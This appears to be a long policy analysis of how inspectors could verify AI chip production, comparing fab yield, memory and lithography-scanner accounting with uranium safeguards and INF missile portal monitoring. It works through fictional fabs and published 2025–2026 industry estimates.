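Material accounting works at an enrichment plant because uranium atoms don't disappear. At a fab, a wafer might have 60 dies on it, but no physical law fixes how many of them work. Northlake reported that 70 percent of its dies worked. If the true figure was 71 percent, it had 3,600 more good dies than it declared that quarter, enough for about 1,700 accelerators. Yields commonly move by more than one percentage point from month to month, so an inspector would have trouble distinguishing a false declaration from an ordinary bad month.

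Uranium accounts also have errors. The reference plant's annual product contains about 27 tonnes of uranium-235, so an error of 0.1 percent would equal 27 kilograms, more than a bomb's worth. But that uranium would be enriched to only 5 percent, and someone would have to enrich it further to make a bomb. The hidden dies at Northlake would only need to be packaged with memory, which is commercial work.

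A chip agreement could bring back some of the certainty of uranium accounting by requiring fabs to keep their rejected dies until inspectors had sampled them. The good and rejected dies from each wafer would then have to add up to 60, much as product and tails add up to feed. But inspectors would also need the customer's test program to check that the rejected dies were bad.

#### Traces

Since 1996, the IAEA has taken environmental samples in cascade halls to detect uranium more highly enriched than the operator declared. Changing a cascade's pipes can also leave evidence. According to Goldston and colleagues, the work would inevitably let some uranium hexafluoride escape, and the gas reacts with moisture in the air to form hydrogen fluoride, which sensors can detect quickly.

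AI wafers leave no special residue, because they pass through the same machines and chemicals as phone wafers. Northlake can switch from one to the other by loading different masks, the plates that carry the circuit patterns. Inspectors could still find the wafers themselves. A wafer spends about three months in the fab, so an inspector who came once a month would have about three chances to find a hidden batch.

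#### What counts as misuse

An operator that has promised to make only reactor fuel violates that commitment as soon as its plant makes highly enriched uranium, and an inspector with a detector can find the evidence in a pipe. An AI chip is legal when it leaves the fab, but its owner might use it in a banned training run two years later, in a data center in another country. Inspecting the fab could not reveal that. If an agreement required only declarations, a fab operator could violate it only by giving a false figure or omitting one.

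The most urgent question in a cascade hall is whether the pipes contain highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can often answer it with a yes or no. At a fab, they would have to count AI wafers, because making 6,500 in a quarter would look as normal as making 6,000.

#### Identity

Chips are much easier to trace than uranium. Uranium gas can't carry a serial number, so an operator could move some of it from one numbered cylinder to another. Inspectors therefore weigh and seal the cylinders. A chipmaker can write a permanent number into each die when it tests the wafer and list the numbers in its declaration. If inspectors later found an accelerator whose number was not on any list, they would have evidence of undeclared production, even if the accelerator was in a data center thousands of kilometres from the fab.

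A dishonest chipmaker could give hidden chips the same numbers as declared ones. Inspectors would notice only if they found both chips with the same number, so this might work for a few hundred chips. It would be riskier for 100,000, because each hidden chip would give inspectors another chance to find a matching pair.

### Chemical plants and missile factories

Declared chemical plants resemble fabs more closely than enrichment plants do. They are ordinary businesses that make many products, often on the same equipment, and only a few of those products interest inspectors. But the checks under the Chemical Weapons Convention are too loose to support a count of chips. At Schedule 2 sites above the declaration thresholds given earlier, inspectors normally give at least 48 hours' notice, can stay up to 96 hours and can visit at most twice a year. They check that the site's activities match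 its declaration and that it is not making weapons agents, but they don't try to account for every kilogram.

The wafers for 10,000 chips fit in eight boxes. Northlake's staff could load these onto a truck in minutes, well within the forty-eight hours, although they would still have to falsify the records.

Missile factories are a better guide to counting finished products. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union could keep building the longer-range SS-25, but that missile's first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. A factory at Votkinsk, east of Moscow, had assembled both missiles.

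The two sides agreed on portal monitoring, in which inspectors watch what leaves a factory without needing to see how it is made. American inspectors lived near the Votkinsk plant and watched its exits around the clock. They could measure any load big enough to be a banned missile, X-ray the missile canisters, and have a few opened each year. Soviet inspectors watched a rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah. The arrangement lasted 13 years, until 2001.

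Baker counts the INF system among the strongest systems in nuclear arms control, and none of these had a known major failure. He notes that the two countries accepted inspections for these missiles before they accepted them for long-range missiles, where more was at stake. He thinks governments could similarly start with a limited system for AI that they could expand quickly. Production declarations with a few visits to each plant might be a reasonable first version.

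Portal monitoring would work best at packaging plants. Nearly everything a packaging plant ships to customers should work, so inspectors could count accelerators at the exit without knowing the yield. Monitoring would be harder at fabs, because outgoing wafers carry both good and bad dies.

The scale is very different, though. A missile canister is about 20 metres long and leaves by rail or on a huge truck, while a worker could carry an accelerator out in a coat pocket. Even one SS-20 leaving Votkinsk would have been a violation, so one good X-ray could have proved it. Accelerators would legally leave a packaging plant by the thousand every day, and inspectors would have to keep a running total. They would probably need automatic scanners to read each chip's number, plus random checks that the crates' contents matched their labels.

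The best arrangement for chips is probably to keep the reports and mailbox declarations used in enrichment safeguards and add counts of the chips leaving packaging plants. A full material balance, like the one used for uranium, is worth attempting only where fabs can keep their rejected dies.

Exit counts would still cover only the plants that inspectors knew about. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that broke the INF Treaty, and in 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty over that missile. The inspectors had left Votkinsk years earlier, but keeping them there would not have helped, because a different manufacturer made the missile.

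## From production figures to a count of chips in existence

With production figures, inspectors can start from a state's last chip inventory and work out how many AI chips the next one should contain:

closing stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − verified destruction

Shopkeepers use the same sum for their shelves, and nuclear inspectors use it for uranium.

| Term | What it counts | Who reports it |
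| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening stock | Every AI chip in the state on the first day, including boxed and broken ones | Owners, through the state's chip inventory |
| Production | Chips that pass their final test for the first time | Packaging and test plants |
| Imports | Finished chips that arrive from abroad | Importers and customs, with a matching report from the exporting state |
| Exports | Finished chips that leave | Exporters and customs, with a matching report from the importing state |
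| Verified destruction | Chips that inspectors agree are beyond repair | Owners, with an inspector's signature |
| Closing stock | Chips that should be there on the last day | Inspectors calculate it and compare it with the new inventory |

Suppose a state starts the year with 2 million AI chips, makes 500,000, imports 900,000, exports 300,000 and destroys 50,000 in front of inspectors. It should end the year with 3,050,000. If the chips' owners can show only 3,020,000, 30,000 chips are missing and may have gone abroad. If inspectors find 3,080,000, the state has 30,000 chips that nobody reported making, importing or owning at the start.

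An owner could hide chips by reporting that they broke, so inspectors need to verify that the chips were destroyed. A chip reported as broken should stay in the count until an inspector has seen its remains.

Worldwide, one state's exports are another's imports, so those two terms cancel, apart from chips in transit, and the stock grows by production minus destruction. Dies and memory stacks that cross a border unfinished need separate accounts of the same form, or the same accelerator could be counted more than once.

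The accounts should count chips by model and convert them to H100-equivalents only afterwards, because experts keep changing how they measure computing power. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for plain 8-bit arithmetic had grown 2.6-fold. A state that kept its accounts in computing power would have to restate them whenever the preferred measure changed.

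### From wafers to installed chips

Calculating the production term takes many smaller sums. Southmere, a second fictional foundry, is larger than Northlake and finishes 100,000 AI wafers a year. Each wafer has 63 dies, the number calculated earlier for dies the size of the H100's. Another company packages them into accelerators, each with two dies and eight memory stacks, like a Blackwell. For simplicity, the packaging line holds the same number of unfinished units at the start and end of the year.

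| Stage | Calculation for the year | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wafers finished | 25,000 in the fab at the start + 102,000 started − 1,500 scrapped − 25,500 in the fab at the end | 100,000 |
| Working dies | 100,000 × 63 × 70 percent | 4,410,000 |
| Dies sent for packaging | 4,410,000 + 300,000 stored at the start − 360,000 stored at the end | 4,350,000 |
| Packages begun | 4,350,000 ÷ 2 | 2,175,000 |
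| Memory stacks used | 2,175,000 × 8 | 17,400,000 |
| Units that pass the final test | 2,175,000 − 87,000 scrapped | 2,088,000 |
| Serial numbers shipped | 2,088,000 + 100,000 in the warehouse at the start − 140,000 at the end | 2,048,000 |
| Units installed by year's end | 2,048,000 − 400,000 waiting for installation − 8,000 returned | 1,640,000 |

The unfinished wafers, stored dies and boxed accelerators are easy to check, because they are all there on the last day for inspectors to count. Scrap is harder to check, because the fab may have thrown it away. If Southmere had secretly finished the 1,500 wafers it reported as scrapped, it would have had about 66,000 extra working dies.

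The last row matters because chips can sit unused for months. Epoch AI estimates that companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but that only 16 million were running, assuming one quarter between sale and operation. An inspector who counted only running chips would have missed a fifth of that total, as well as any unsold chips. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the start of 2026, compared with about 1.3 million shipped.

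### Unfinished, repaired and returned chips

The stages happen at different times, so comparing figures from the same quarter can make honest plants look dishonest. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's AI chips (TPUs) in the third quarter of 2026, 65 percent more than in the second, which implies second-quarter shipments of about 485,000.

Epoch AI assumes that foundries finish about 77 percent of the logic wafers for a quarter's sales one quarter earlier. On that assumption, the foundry would have finished enough dies in the second quarter for about 727,000 TPUs. An inspector who compared that with the 485,000 TPUs shipped would think dies for 242,000 were missing, when they were still being packaged and tested.

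If each lot of wafers keeps its number through to the finished accelerators, inspectors can avoid this error by comparing January's wafers with the chips they became in June. Using totals for a whole year also reduces the error, but not by much when output is growing quickly.

Inspectors also have to avoid counting a chip twice. AMD wrote down $800 million of MI308X accelerators in 2025 after the United States restricted their export to China, then reversed $360 million of the write-down when it got licences and sold some of the chips. Epoch AI had already counted the whole batch as production, so it left the later sales out of its shipment figures.

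Repairs cause a similar problem. Suppose technicians fix 5,000 of the 8,000 accelerators that Southmere's customers returned and send them back out. These should keep their serial numbers and stay out of the production figure. The other 3,000 are beyond repair, so the customers get new units, which count as production, and the old ones go to the inspectors for destruction. Someone who wanted to hide chips could report all 8,000 as beyond repair and secretly sell the 5,000 that work. Inspectors could prevent this by asking to receive every chip reported as beyond repair.

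A foundry might also store dies that failed the test for its top model and use them a year later in a cheaper model that needs fewer working parts. It should record these dies as moving from rejected to working, because otherwise more working dies would leave the plant than it had declared.

### A two-point error in yield

Southmere's 100,000 wafers carry 6.3 million dies, so each percentage point of yield equals 63,000 dies. If Southmere declared a yield of 70 percent when the true figure was 72, it could hide 126,000 working dies. At two dies each, those would make 63,000 accelerators, of which about 60,000 would work after packaging. If each matched a B200, they would have the computing power of about 139,000 H100s.

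Real volumes are larger. Epoch AI's figures imply that the four biggest American designers of AI chips used about 350,000 of TSMC's advanced wafers in 2025. If each wafer held 63 dies, two percentage points of yield would amount to 441,000 dies.

As at Northlake, a lie this small could pass for normal variation. But if Southmere had to keep its rejected dies, it would be 126,000 short, or about one in fifteen of the rejected dies it should have.

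### Counting the memory

The memory makers' figures could reveal the hidden dies. The table shows how much memory was used in each of four chips sold in 2025. The figures in gigabytes come from Epoch AI, as does the number of stacks on the Ascend 910B, an accelerator from the Chinese company Huawei.

| Chip | Main processor dies | Memory stacks | Memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H200 | 1 | 6 | 141 GB |
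| Nvidia B200 | 2 | 8 | 192 GB |
| Nvidia B300 | 2 | 8 | 288 GB |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 1 | 4 | 64 GB |

At Blackwell's ratio of four HBM stacks per die, the 126,000 hidden dies would need 504,000 stacks. For B300s, that is about 18 million gigabytes. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) puts the usual price of HBM at $10 to $20 per gigabyte, so someone would have to buy $180 million to $360 million worth of memory without leaving a record.

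The memory count helps because it doesn't depend on the foundry's yield. A memory maker tests its stacks before selling them, and the packaging plant pays for each one, so both companies should have the same number in their books. If the plant received 17.4 million stacks, used them all and put eight in each package, it began 2,175,000 packages, whatever Southmere said about its dies.

The improvement is large for an inspector who knows only the industry's typical yields. Across the 50 to 85 percent range of die yields given earlier, Southmere's output could vary by 2.2 million dies, enough for 1.1 million accelerators. Packaging yields vary much less, typically from 95 to 99 percent for mature packaging. If the memory count establishes how many packages were begun, the uncertainty is only 87,000 accelerators, though it would be larger for the newer type of packaging used for Blackwell.

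A packaging plant could still exploit that doubt on its own. By declaring a yield one percentage point too low, it could hide 21,750 accelerators even if the die and memory counts were both correct. The best remedy is to require the plant to keep its failed packages. Southmere's packager has only 87,000 of them a year, compared with 1.9 million rejected dies at the fab, and each failed package should contain two dies and eight memory stacks.

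The packager also has to report its output by model, because an H200 needs six memory stacks per die and a B200 needs only four. If the packager claimed to have made 100,000 H200s but had put those dies into 50,000 B200s, it would have 200,000 stacks to spare, enough for 25,000 more B200s made with hidden dies.

This kind of comparison has already worked with outside estimates. Epoch AI could not match 36 percent of the world's HBM supply for the last quarter of 2024, or about $2.65 billion worth, to the four American designers it tracks. The most likely explanation was that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before American export controls took effect at the end of December. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to Chinese companies that month. If these were mostly 16-gigabyte stacks, they would have cost $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion. The unmatched share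 fell to 15 percent in the next quarter.

Seven million stacks would be enough for 1.75 million Ascend 910Bs, about four times as many as Huawei is thought to have made in 2024. This discrepancy was so large that anyone with the memory figures could have seen that Huawei or other Chinese designers had enough memory to make many more chips later. Estimates like these would not reveal a quantity as small as 504,000 stacks, so inspectors would need the companies' own counts. Epoch AI treats its quarterly remainders with caution because they also include unused capacity, smaller customers and error.

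### When several plants lie together

The memory check works only if the memory makers report honestly. The table shows what would reveal the 126,000 hidden dies, depending on who falsified their figures.

| Who lies | What doesn't add up |
| --- | --- |
| Foundry | The packager received 126,000 more dies than the foundry says it sent |
| Foundry and packager | Memory makers shipped 504,000 more stacks than the packager says it received |
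| Foundry, packager and a memory maker | Nothing in the production figures |

The second case could happen without collusion between companies, because TSMC both makes dies and packages them. For TSMC's chips, the memory makers' figures are therefore the first independent check. Samsung makes logic chips and HBM and does advanced packaging, all in South Korea, so it alone could produce consistent false figures for the whole chain. A government with all three stages on its territory could also order separate companies to make their figures agree.

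The memory maker's part in such a scheme would be small. At the prices above, the 2025 HBM market of about $35 billion comes to 1.75 to 3.5 billion gigabytes. A company with a third of that market would have to hide 1.5 to 3 percent of its output to supply the memory for 63,000 B300s. It could do so by misreporting its yield, which would be no harder for it than it was for Southmere.

Coordinating false declarations is much harder when the companies are in different countries whose governments distrust each other. A packaging plant in one country and a memory maker in another would each need to trust the other's managers to keep the secret for years. An agreement should have companies report directly to the inspectors before seeing each other's figures. Otherwise, the packager could see how many memory stacks the memory maker had declared and adjust its own number to match.

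For AI chips without HBM, inspectors would have only the fab's figures and the designer's orders.

### How many AI chips exist

Nobody has counted the world's AI chips, so the best public figures are estimates of sales that Epoch AI makes from company accounts. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), Epoch AI first estimated the total in January 2026, at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Its later estimate of 20 million for the end of 2025 is higher partly because the January release used Nvidia's revenue only up to October.

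Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It counts chips that companies have delivered, whether or not anyone has installed them, and it doesn't subtract chips that have since failed or gone out of use. Most of its 90 percent ranges run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate.

If the whole 20 million were that uncertain, the true figure could be anywhere from 13 million to 30 million. The range for the total is probably narrower, since an overestimate for one chip can offset an underestimate for another. But Nvidia's chips make up more than 60 percent of the computing power, so a mistake about Nvidia would affect most of the total.

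For Nvidia, You and colleagues divide the revenue from AI computing products by an estimated price per chip. They could test the result against Jensen Huang's public statement that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) for $100 billion by October 2025, excluding China, an average of $25,000 per chip. However, they estimate from Nvidia's accounts that Hopper revenue was about $126 billion, which would be 5 million chips at $25,000 each or 4.2 million at $30,000. Some of the money probably came from other parts of the servers, or Huang may have rounded his numbers.

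Other companies require different methods:

- Google doesn't publish TPU numbers, so You and colleagues estimate what it pays Broadcom and divide by a price built up from manufacturing costs and Broadcom's likely profit margin.
- For Amazon, they start from two data center campuses with about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips between them, assume that these hold about half of all Trainium2s, and arrive at 2 to 3 million.
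- For Huawei, they rely on other analysts, who disagree. For 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated about 805,000 Ascend chips and the brokerage Bernstein 700,000, while the US Commerce Department said 200,000. The official figure may include only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain.

Production declarations would replace this guesswork with counts for new chips.

Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power added by new chips each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If sales had always grown at that rate, 12 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents would have been sold in 2025. Buyers would get another 30 million in 2026, bringing the total to about 50 million by the end of the year. These figures are extrapolations, and Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown, though it says they may only reflect a lull between generations of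 Nvidia chips.

### The unknown opening stock

Inspectors can use production figures to work out how much the stock of chips has changed, but they also need an opening figure to work out its size. If that figure is 10 million chips too low, every closing figure after it will be 10 million too low as well, even if all the declarations from then on are perfect.

The error does shrink as a share of the total. Suppose an agreement starts at the end of 2026 with 50 million H100-equivalents in existence, of which 10 million are missing from the inventories. The table shows the missing share under different rates of production, assuming nobody finds the missing chips and none wear out.

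| End of year | Sales keep growing 2.5 times a year | Sales stay at 30 million a year | Production stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 20% of 50 million | 20% of 50 million | 20% of 50 million |
| 2027 | 8% of 125 million | 12.5% of 80 million | 20% of 50 million |
| 2028 | 3% of 313 million | 9% of 110 million | 20% of 50 million |

At the recent rate of growth, the missing chips' share of the total halves about every nine months. An agreement that limited production would slow this decline, and a ban on new chips would stop it. A treaty as strict as the one Scher and colleagues want would therefore need a much better opening count than one that only required states to exchange figures. In all three cases, 10 million chips are still missing, and by the drafters' own argument that number matters more than the share.

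The error is also much worse for some states than for others. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's stock but roughly a third of China's.

Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips combines two methods. The first adds up the chips in indictments and news reports, then scales up the total to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that between 10 and 80 percent of smuggling is detected, and this wide range accounts for much of the uncertainty. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell. The methods gave 530,000 and 700,000.

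China got about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own plants, judging by the comparison in the same report. Its total at the end of 2025 could therefore have been between 1.5 million and 2.8 million. The Chinese government might not know that total either, because companies that bought smuggled chips have good reasons not to register them.

Inspectors could find similar gaps in places with much better records. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 processors. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, but nobody has proved that, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none did.

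There is little public information about where chips are. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), compiled by an investment firm, lists systems containing 460,904 installed Hopper chips, less than an eighth of the 4 million that Huang said Nvidia had sold outside China. Most of the rest are probably in ordinary commercial data centers that the index doesn't track, but an inspector would have to confirm that.

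The only way to correct the opening stock is to find the chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a low-tech method in which inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure none leave. This covers the chips that owners declare. Chip designers' old sales records would be the best guide to undeclared chips. Inspectors could match the serial numbers of chips sold against those in the inventories and ask the first buyer of each missing chip where it went.

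The records would not have to go back far. If sales had grown 2.5-fold every year, chips from 2025 and 2026 would make up 84 percent of everything sold by the end of 2026, and adding 2024 would bring the share to 94 percent. Older chips are also nearing the end of their usual lifespan, which You and colleagues put at three to six years.

The first buyer may have resold the chips, however, or may have been a shell company that no longer exists. In the largest smuggling case so far, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of selling $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which passed most of them to brokers who sent them to China. Supermicro's sales records would lead inspectors to the front company, but the inspectors would need the brokers' records to find the servers.

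## Lithography scanners and other tools as a measure of output

Every wafer in a fab has to go through certain machines, and each machine has a maximum speed. An inspector who knows which machines a fab has can therefore calculate the most wafers it could have made in a month, even if the manager lies about its output. Lithography scanners are the obvious machines to count first because they are the most expensive tools in a leading-edge fab, they are hard to hide, and only ASML sells EUV scanners.

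Under Baker's outline of a verification system for AI chips, states would tell an international body about their chips and "the machines that make them", including where both are located.

### Calculating the ceiling

A wafer goes back to a scanner for every layer of its circuits, so one that needs 20 exposures takes up scanner time 20 times. That gives a simple limit:

wafers per month ≤ scanners × wafers per hour × hours × availability ÷ exposures per wafer

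In a toolmaker's brochure, "wafers per hour" means passes through the machine per hour. Availability is the share of time the machine is able to run.

A scanner that handles 200 wafers an hour would make 144,000 exposures in a 720-hour month if it never stopped. At 80 percent availability it would make 115,200, enough for 5,760 wafers at 20 exposures each. If these were all AI wafers with Northlake's yield, they would hold about 242,000 working dies, roughly what Northlake shipped in a whole quarter.

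### A current EUV scanner

Published figures are available for some of these inputs. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 gives a throughput of 230 wafers an hour for its main EUV model, the NXE:3800E, compared with 160 for the previous model.

Availability is less certain. It is approaching 90 percent for High-NA scanners, a newer type of EUV machine that prints finer patterns, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Established models should do at least as well, so 90 percent is a reasonable assumption for them.

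The number of exposures is the hardest input to find, because chipmakers rarely publish it. Analysts usually estimate about 14 EUV exposures for TSMC's 5-nanometre family and about 25 for its first 3-nanometre process.

| Input | First example | NXE:3800E, 5-nanometre family | NXE:3800E, first 3-nanometre process |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wafers per hour | 200 | 230 | 230 |
| Hours in the month | 720 | 720 | 720 |
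| Availability | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| EUV exposures per wafer | 20 | 14 | 25 |
| Most wafers per month | 5,760 | 10,600 | 6,000 |

Newer processes use more EUV layers, as Tom's Hardware notes, so a fab that moves to a newer process gets fewer wafers from the same scanners. An inspector who used the 3-nanometre exposure count for a 5-nanometre fab would set the ceiling on its output 44 percent too low and might wrongly accuse its manager of lying. The fab would have to declare the number of exposures for each process, but not what each layer does.

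If Northlake's four EUV scanners are NXE:3800Es, they could process at most about 128,000 wafers of 5-nanometre logic a quarter. Northlake declared an installed capacity of 30,000 and an output of 24,000, so judging by the scanner count alone, it could have made more than five times what it reported.

A gap like this can have innocent causes. ASML rates its scanners at a standard dose of light, and many real layers need a higher dose, which slows the machine. Engineers also run test wafers and reprint layers that came out badly. Or Northlake may have too few of some other tool. But an inspector with only a list of scanners couldn't rule out that the manager was hiding wafers.

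Counting actual exposures would narrow the gap a lot. Baker suggests putting instruments on chipmaking machines, or on their power supplies, to monitor production. Northlake's 24,000 wafers should have taken about 336,000 EUV exposures. If the scanners' counters showed 420,000, the manager would have to explain the extra 84,000, enough for 6,000 wafers. Over a single quarter, some of the extra exposures could be on unfinished wafers, so a full year would be a fairer test.

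ASML evidently gets some of this information already. It reported that its customers had run more than 400,000 wafers through High-NA scanners by the end of 2025. That is a low total for several machines, since one older EUV scanner running nonstop at 160 wafers an hour could make as many passes in 104 days. Most of the High-NA machines were in research and development, where a scanner may run far below capacity for years.

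### Older scanners and repeated exposures

Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use light with a much longer wavelength than EUV. The best of them are immersion scanners, which hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines. They still can't print the smallest patterns on an advanced chip in a single exposure, so the fab has to split such a layer into several exposures, or print it once and then use etching and deposition to multiply the lines.

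Chinese fabs depend on these methods because they cannot buy EUV scanners. heise online's *Lithography systems* (2025) names the NXT:1980Di as one of the models ASML could still sell to China. ASML rates it at 275 wafers an hour, which works out to about 178,000 wafer exposures a month at 90 percent availability.

If a process has 14 layers too fine for a single immersion exposure and another 20 that need only one each, the ceiling on output depends heavily on how the fab prints the fine layers.

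| Exposures per fine layer | Immersion exposures per wafer | Most wafers a month, one scanner | Most wafers a month, 20 scanners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 48 | 3,700 | 74,000 |
| 3 | 62 | 2,900 | 57,000 |
| 4 | 76 | 2,300 | 47,000 |

Each scanner supports fewer wafers than an EUV machine would, and inspectors are much less sure how many. For a fab with 20 scanners, the gap between the top and bottom rows is about 27,000 wafers a month. At Northlake's yield, that would be 1.1 million working dies, although a process with so many exposures would probably yield less. If inspectors don't know which method the fab uses, they have to treat the top row as its maximum output, and a dishonest fab that needs only two exposures per layer gains nothing by saying so.

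A scanner count is even less useful when a fab multiplies lines by etching, because the fab is replacing exposures with steps on etching and deposition tools. Inspectors would need to count those tools too.

DUV scanners are also far more common. ASML's *Financial performance* for 2025 lists sales of 279 DUV scanners and 48 EUV scanners that year. The DUV total includes simpler models that can't be used for the finest layers, but ASML expected to be able to make about 130 immersion scanners in 2026. It also plans an immersion model that can process 330 wafers an hour, a fifth more than the NXT:1980Di.

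### What ASML discloses

ASML publishes how many lithography machines it sells each quarter. The table combines ASML's annual figures (ASML, 2026), the figures for the first two quarters of 2026 from its July results (ASML, 2026), and the third-quarter figures that Tom's Hardware reported.

| Period | New machines | Used machines | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 380 | 38 | 418 |
| 2025 | 300 | 27 | 327 |
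| First quarter of 2026 | 67 | 12 | 79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 86 | 5 | 91 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 113 | 8 | 121 |

The third-quarter total includes 45 immersion scanners and 17 EUV scanners. The EUV scanners brought in €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each. ASML's annual report puts total 2025 sales at 535 systems, but 208 of those were measurement and inspection tools.

ASML aimed to make about 65 standard EUV scanners in 2026, up from 44 sold in 2025. It planned to raise capacity by 30 percent in 2027, to about 85 machines, and was considering another 30 percent in 2028, to about 110. By the time it reported third-quarter results, it thought even that would not meet demand. It was already receiving orders for 2028, and some customers were asking about 2030. Inspectors who could see the order book would know about large increases in capacity years before any wafers came out.

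ASML also breaks down its equipment sales by country. In the third quarter of 2026, Taiwan accounted for 32 percent, South Korea 31, China 23, the United States 13 and the rest of Asia 1. These are shares of revenue, and an EUV scanner costs several times as much as a DUV one, so converting them into numbers of machines requires knowing the mix of the two types.

China's share had been 42 percent a year earlier, according to Taipei Times (2025). The share fell sharply, but ASML's revenue grew by 55 percent over the same period, so the value of its sales to China fell by only about a sixth.

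Much less is public about machines already in use, and ASML does not publish a list by plant. Its annual sales from 2018 through 2025 add up to about 300 EUV scanners. Most are probably still running, because ASML says about 95 percent of all the systems it sold in the last 30 years are still in use.

ASML must know a good deal more. Its engineers work at customers' fabs, replace parts and install upgrades. Service and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion in 2025 and slightly more in the first nine months of 2026. The company attributes the growth in 2025 partly to some customers using their machines more heavily.

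An agreement could require toolmakers, which have no stake in a fab's output figures, to report each machine's serial number, location and current model every year. If ASML had delivered eight scanners to Northlake's owner and the declaration for Building A listed four, inspectors could ask about the other four. Export licences could provide a second record. Immersion scanners already needed a Dutch licence to leave the EU, and in January 2025 the Netherlands extended the requirement to certain measurement and inspection systems.

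### Tools for memory, packaging and testing

The same calculation works at any stage where every product has to use a particular kind of machine.

For HBM, one such machine is the deep etcher, which cuts the holes for the vertical connections through the memory dies. Deep etchers in a memory fab are a fairly good sign that the fab makes HBM or plans to, but they are not proof, because makers of image sensors and other devices use similar tools.

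Bonders, which place the dies on top of one another, limit the number of finished stacks. Suppose a bonder can place 500 dies an hour and runs 80 percent of the time. It would then place 288,000 dies a month. A 36-gigabyte stack for a B300 typically has 12 memory dies, so the bonder could build 24,000 stacks, enough for 3,000 accelerators. A 24-gigabyte stack for a B200 has eight, so the bonder could build 36,000, enough for 4,500 accelerators.

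Bonders are harder to track than scanners because they are much smaller and cheaper, and several companies make them, including Hanmi in South Korea and ASMPT, headquartered in Singapore. The bonding method may also change. ASML describes a growing trend of bonding whole wafers together, which joins hundreds of dies in one step. If memory makers adopted this for HBM, the number of die bonders would no longer limit how many stacks they could make.

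Packaging tools are also changing quickly. In 2025 ASML shipped its first scanner for advanced packaging, the XT:260, which it says is up to four times as productive as existing machines. A packager could replace four older machines with one XT:260 and keep the same capacity, but its equipment list would be much shorter.

Inspection tools are a poor measure of output because a fab doesn't have to inspect every wafer. Electron-beam inspection is slow enough that fabs mostly use it on samples, even though ASML's newest system uses 25 beams and works ten times as fast as a single-beam one. A manager making secret wafers could inspect fewer of them, or none, and accept more defects.

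Testing is harder to skip. At Northlake's yield of 70 percent, two untested dies picked at random would both work only 49 percent of the time, so a packager that skipped testing would waste more than half of its packages, along with the expensive memory in them. But testing doesn't set a firm ceiling on output either, because a company can shorten the test. A machine that tests one accelerator at a time and is available 80 percent of the time can handle about 3,500 a month if the final test takes ten minutes, and twice as many if it takes five.

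A fab's output is capped by whichever essential type of machine has the least capacity. If Northlake had only enough etchers for 12,000 wafers a month, its ceiling would fall from about 43,000 wafers to 12,000, close to the 10,000 a month it declared. This is a good reason to declare many kinds of tools, as the broad equipment definition from Scher and colleagues would allow. But a few more etchers are much easier to buy than another EUV scanner, so a cheater could raise the etcher limit more easily than the scanner limit.

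### How well the machines measure AI chips

Most scanners never print an AI chip, so the parties to an agreement would learn very little about AI from even a perfect list of them. At 14 EUV exposures per wafer, three NXE:3800Es running at the ceiling calculated above could have printed all the EUV layers on the roughly 350,000 TSMC wafers that the four biggest American designers used in 2025. Real scanners are slower, but even at a quarter of that speed, 11 would have been enough. ASML planned to build about 65 in 2026.

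Memory makers also use EUV scanners, and accounted for 46 percent of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026. Samsung makes both memory and logic, so it might be able to move a scanner from one to the other without buying anything.

A scanner count can put an upper limit on a fab's total output, but it can't show how much of that output was for AI. A government that used scanners to cap AI chips would also have to cap chips for phones and laptops. The larger concern for a declaration is that a single undeclared EUV scanner, in an otherwise complete fab, could print enough wafers for more than 400,000 working AI dies a month.

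#### Upgrades and parts

The number of machines can stay the same while their output grows. If upgrades took each of Northlake's four scanners from 160 to 230 wafers an hour, the fab would gain almost as much capacity as it would from buying two more of the old ones, but there would be no delivery for anyone to see.

Upgrading installed scanners is already a large business. In 2025 ASML upgraded so many NXE:3800Es at customers' sites that a substantial part of its EUV revenue moved from machine sales to service. In the third quarter of 2026, demand for productivity upgrades was the main reason service revenue was about €400 million above ASML's forecast. The next EUV model, due in early 2027, will process 260 wafers an hour, 30 more than the current model. Tom's Hardware calculates that this adds 21,600 exposures a month if the machine never stops. That is enough for about 1,500 more wafers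 at 14 exposures each.

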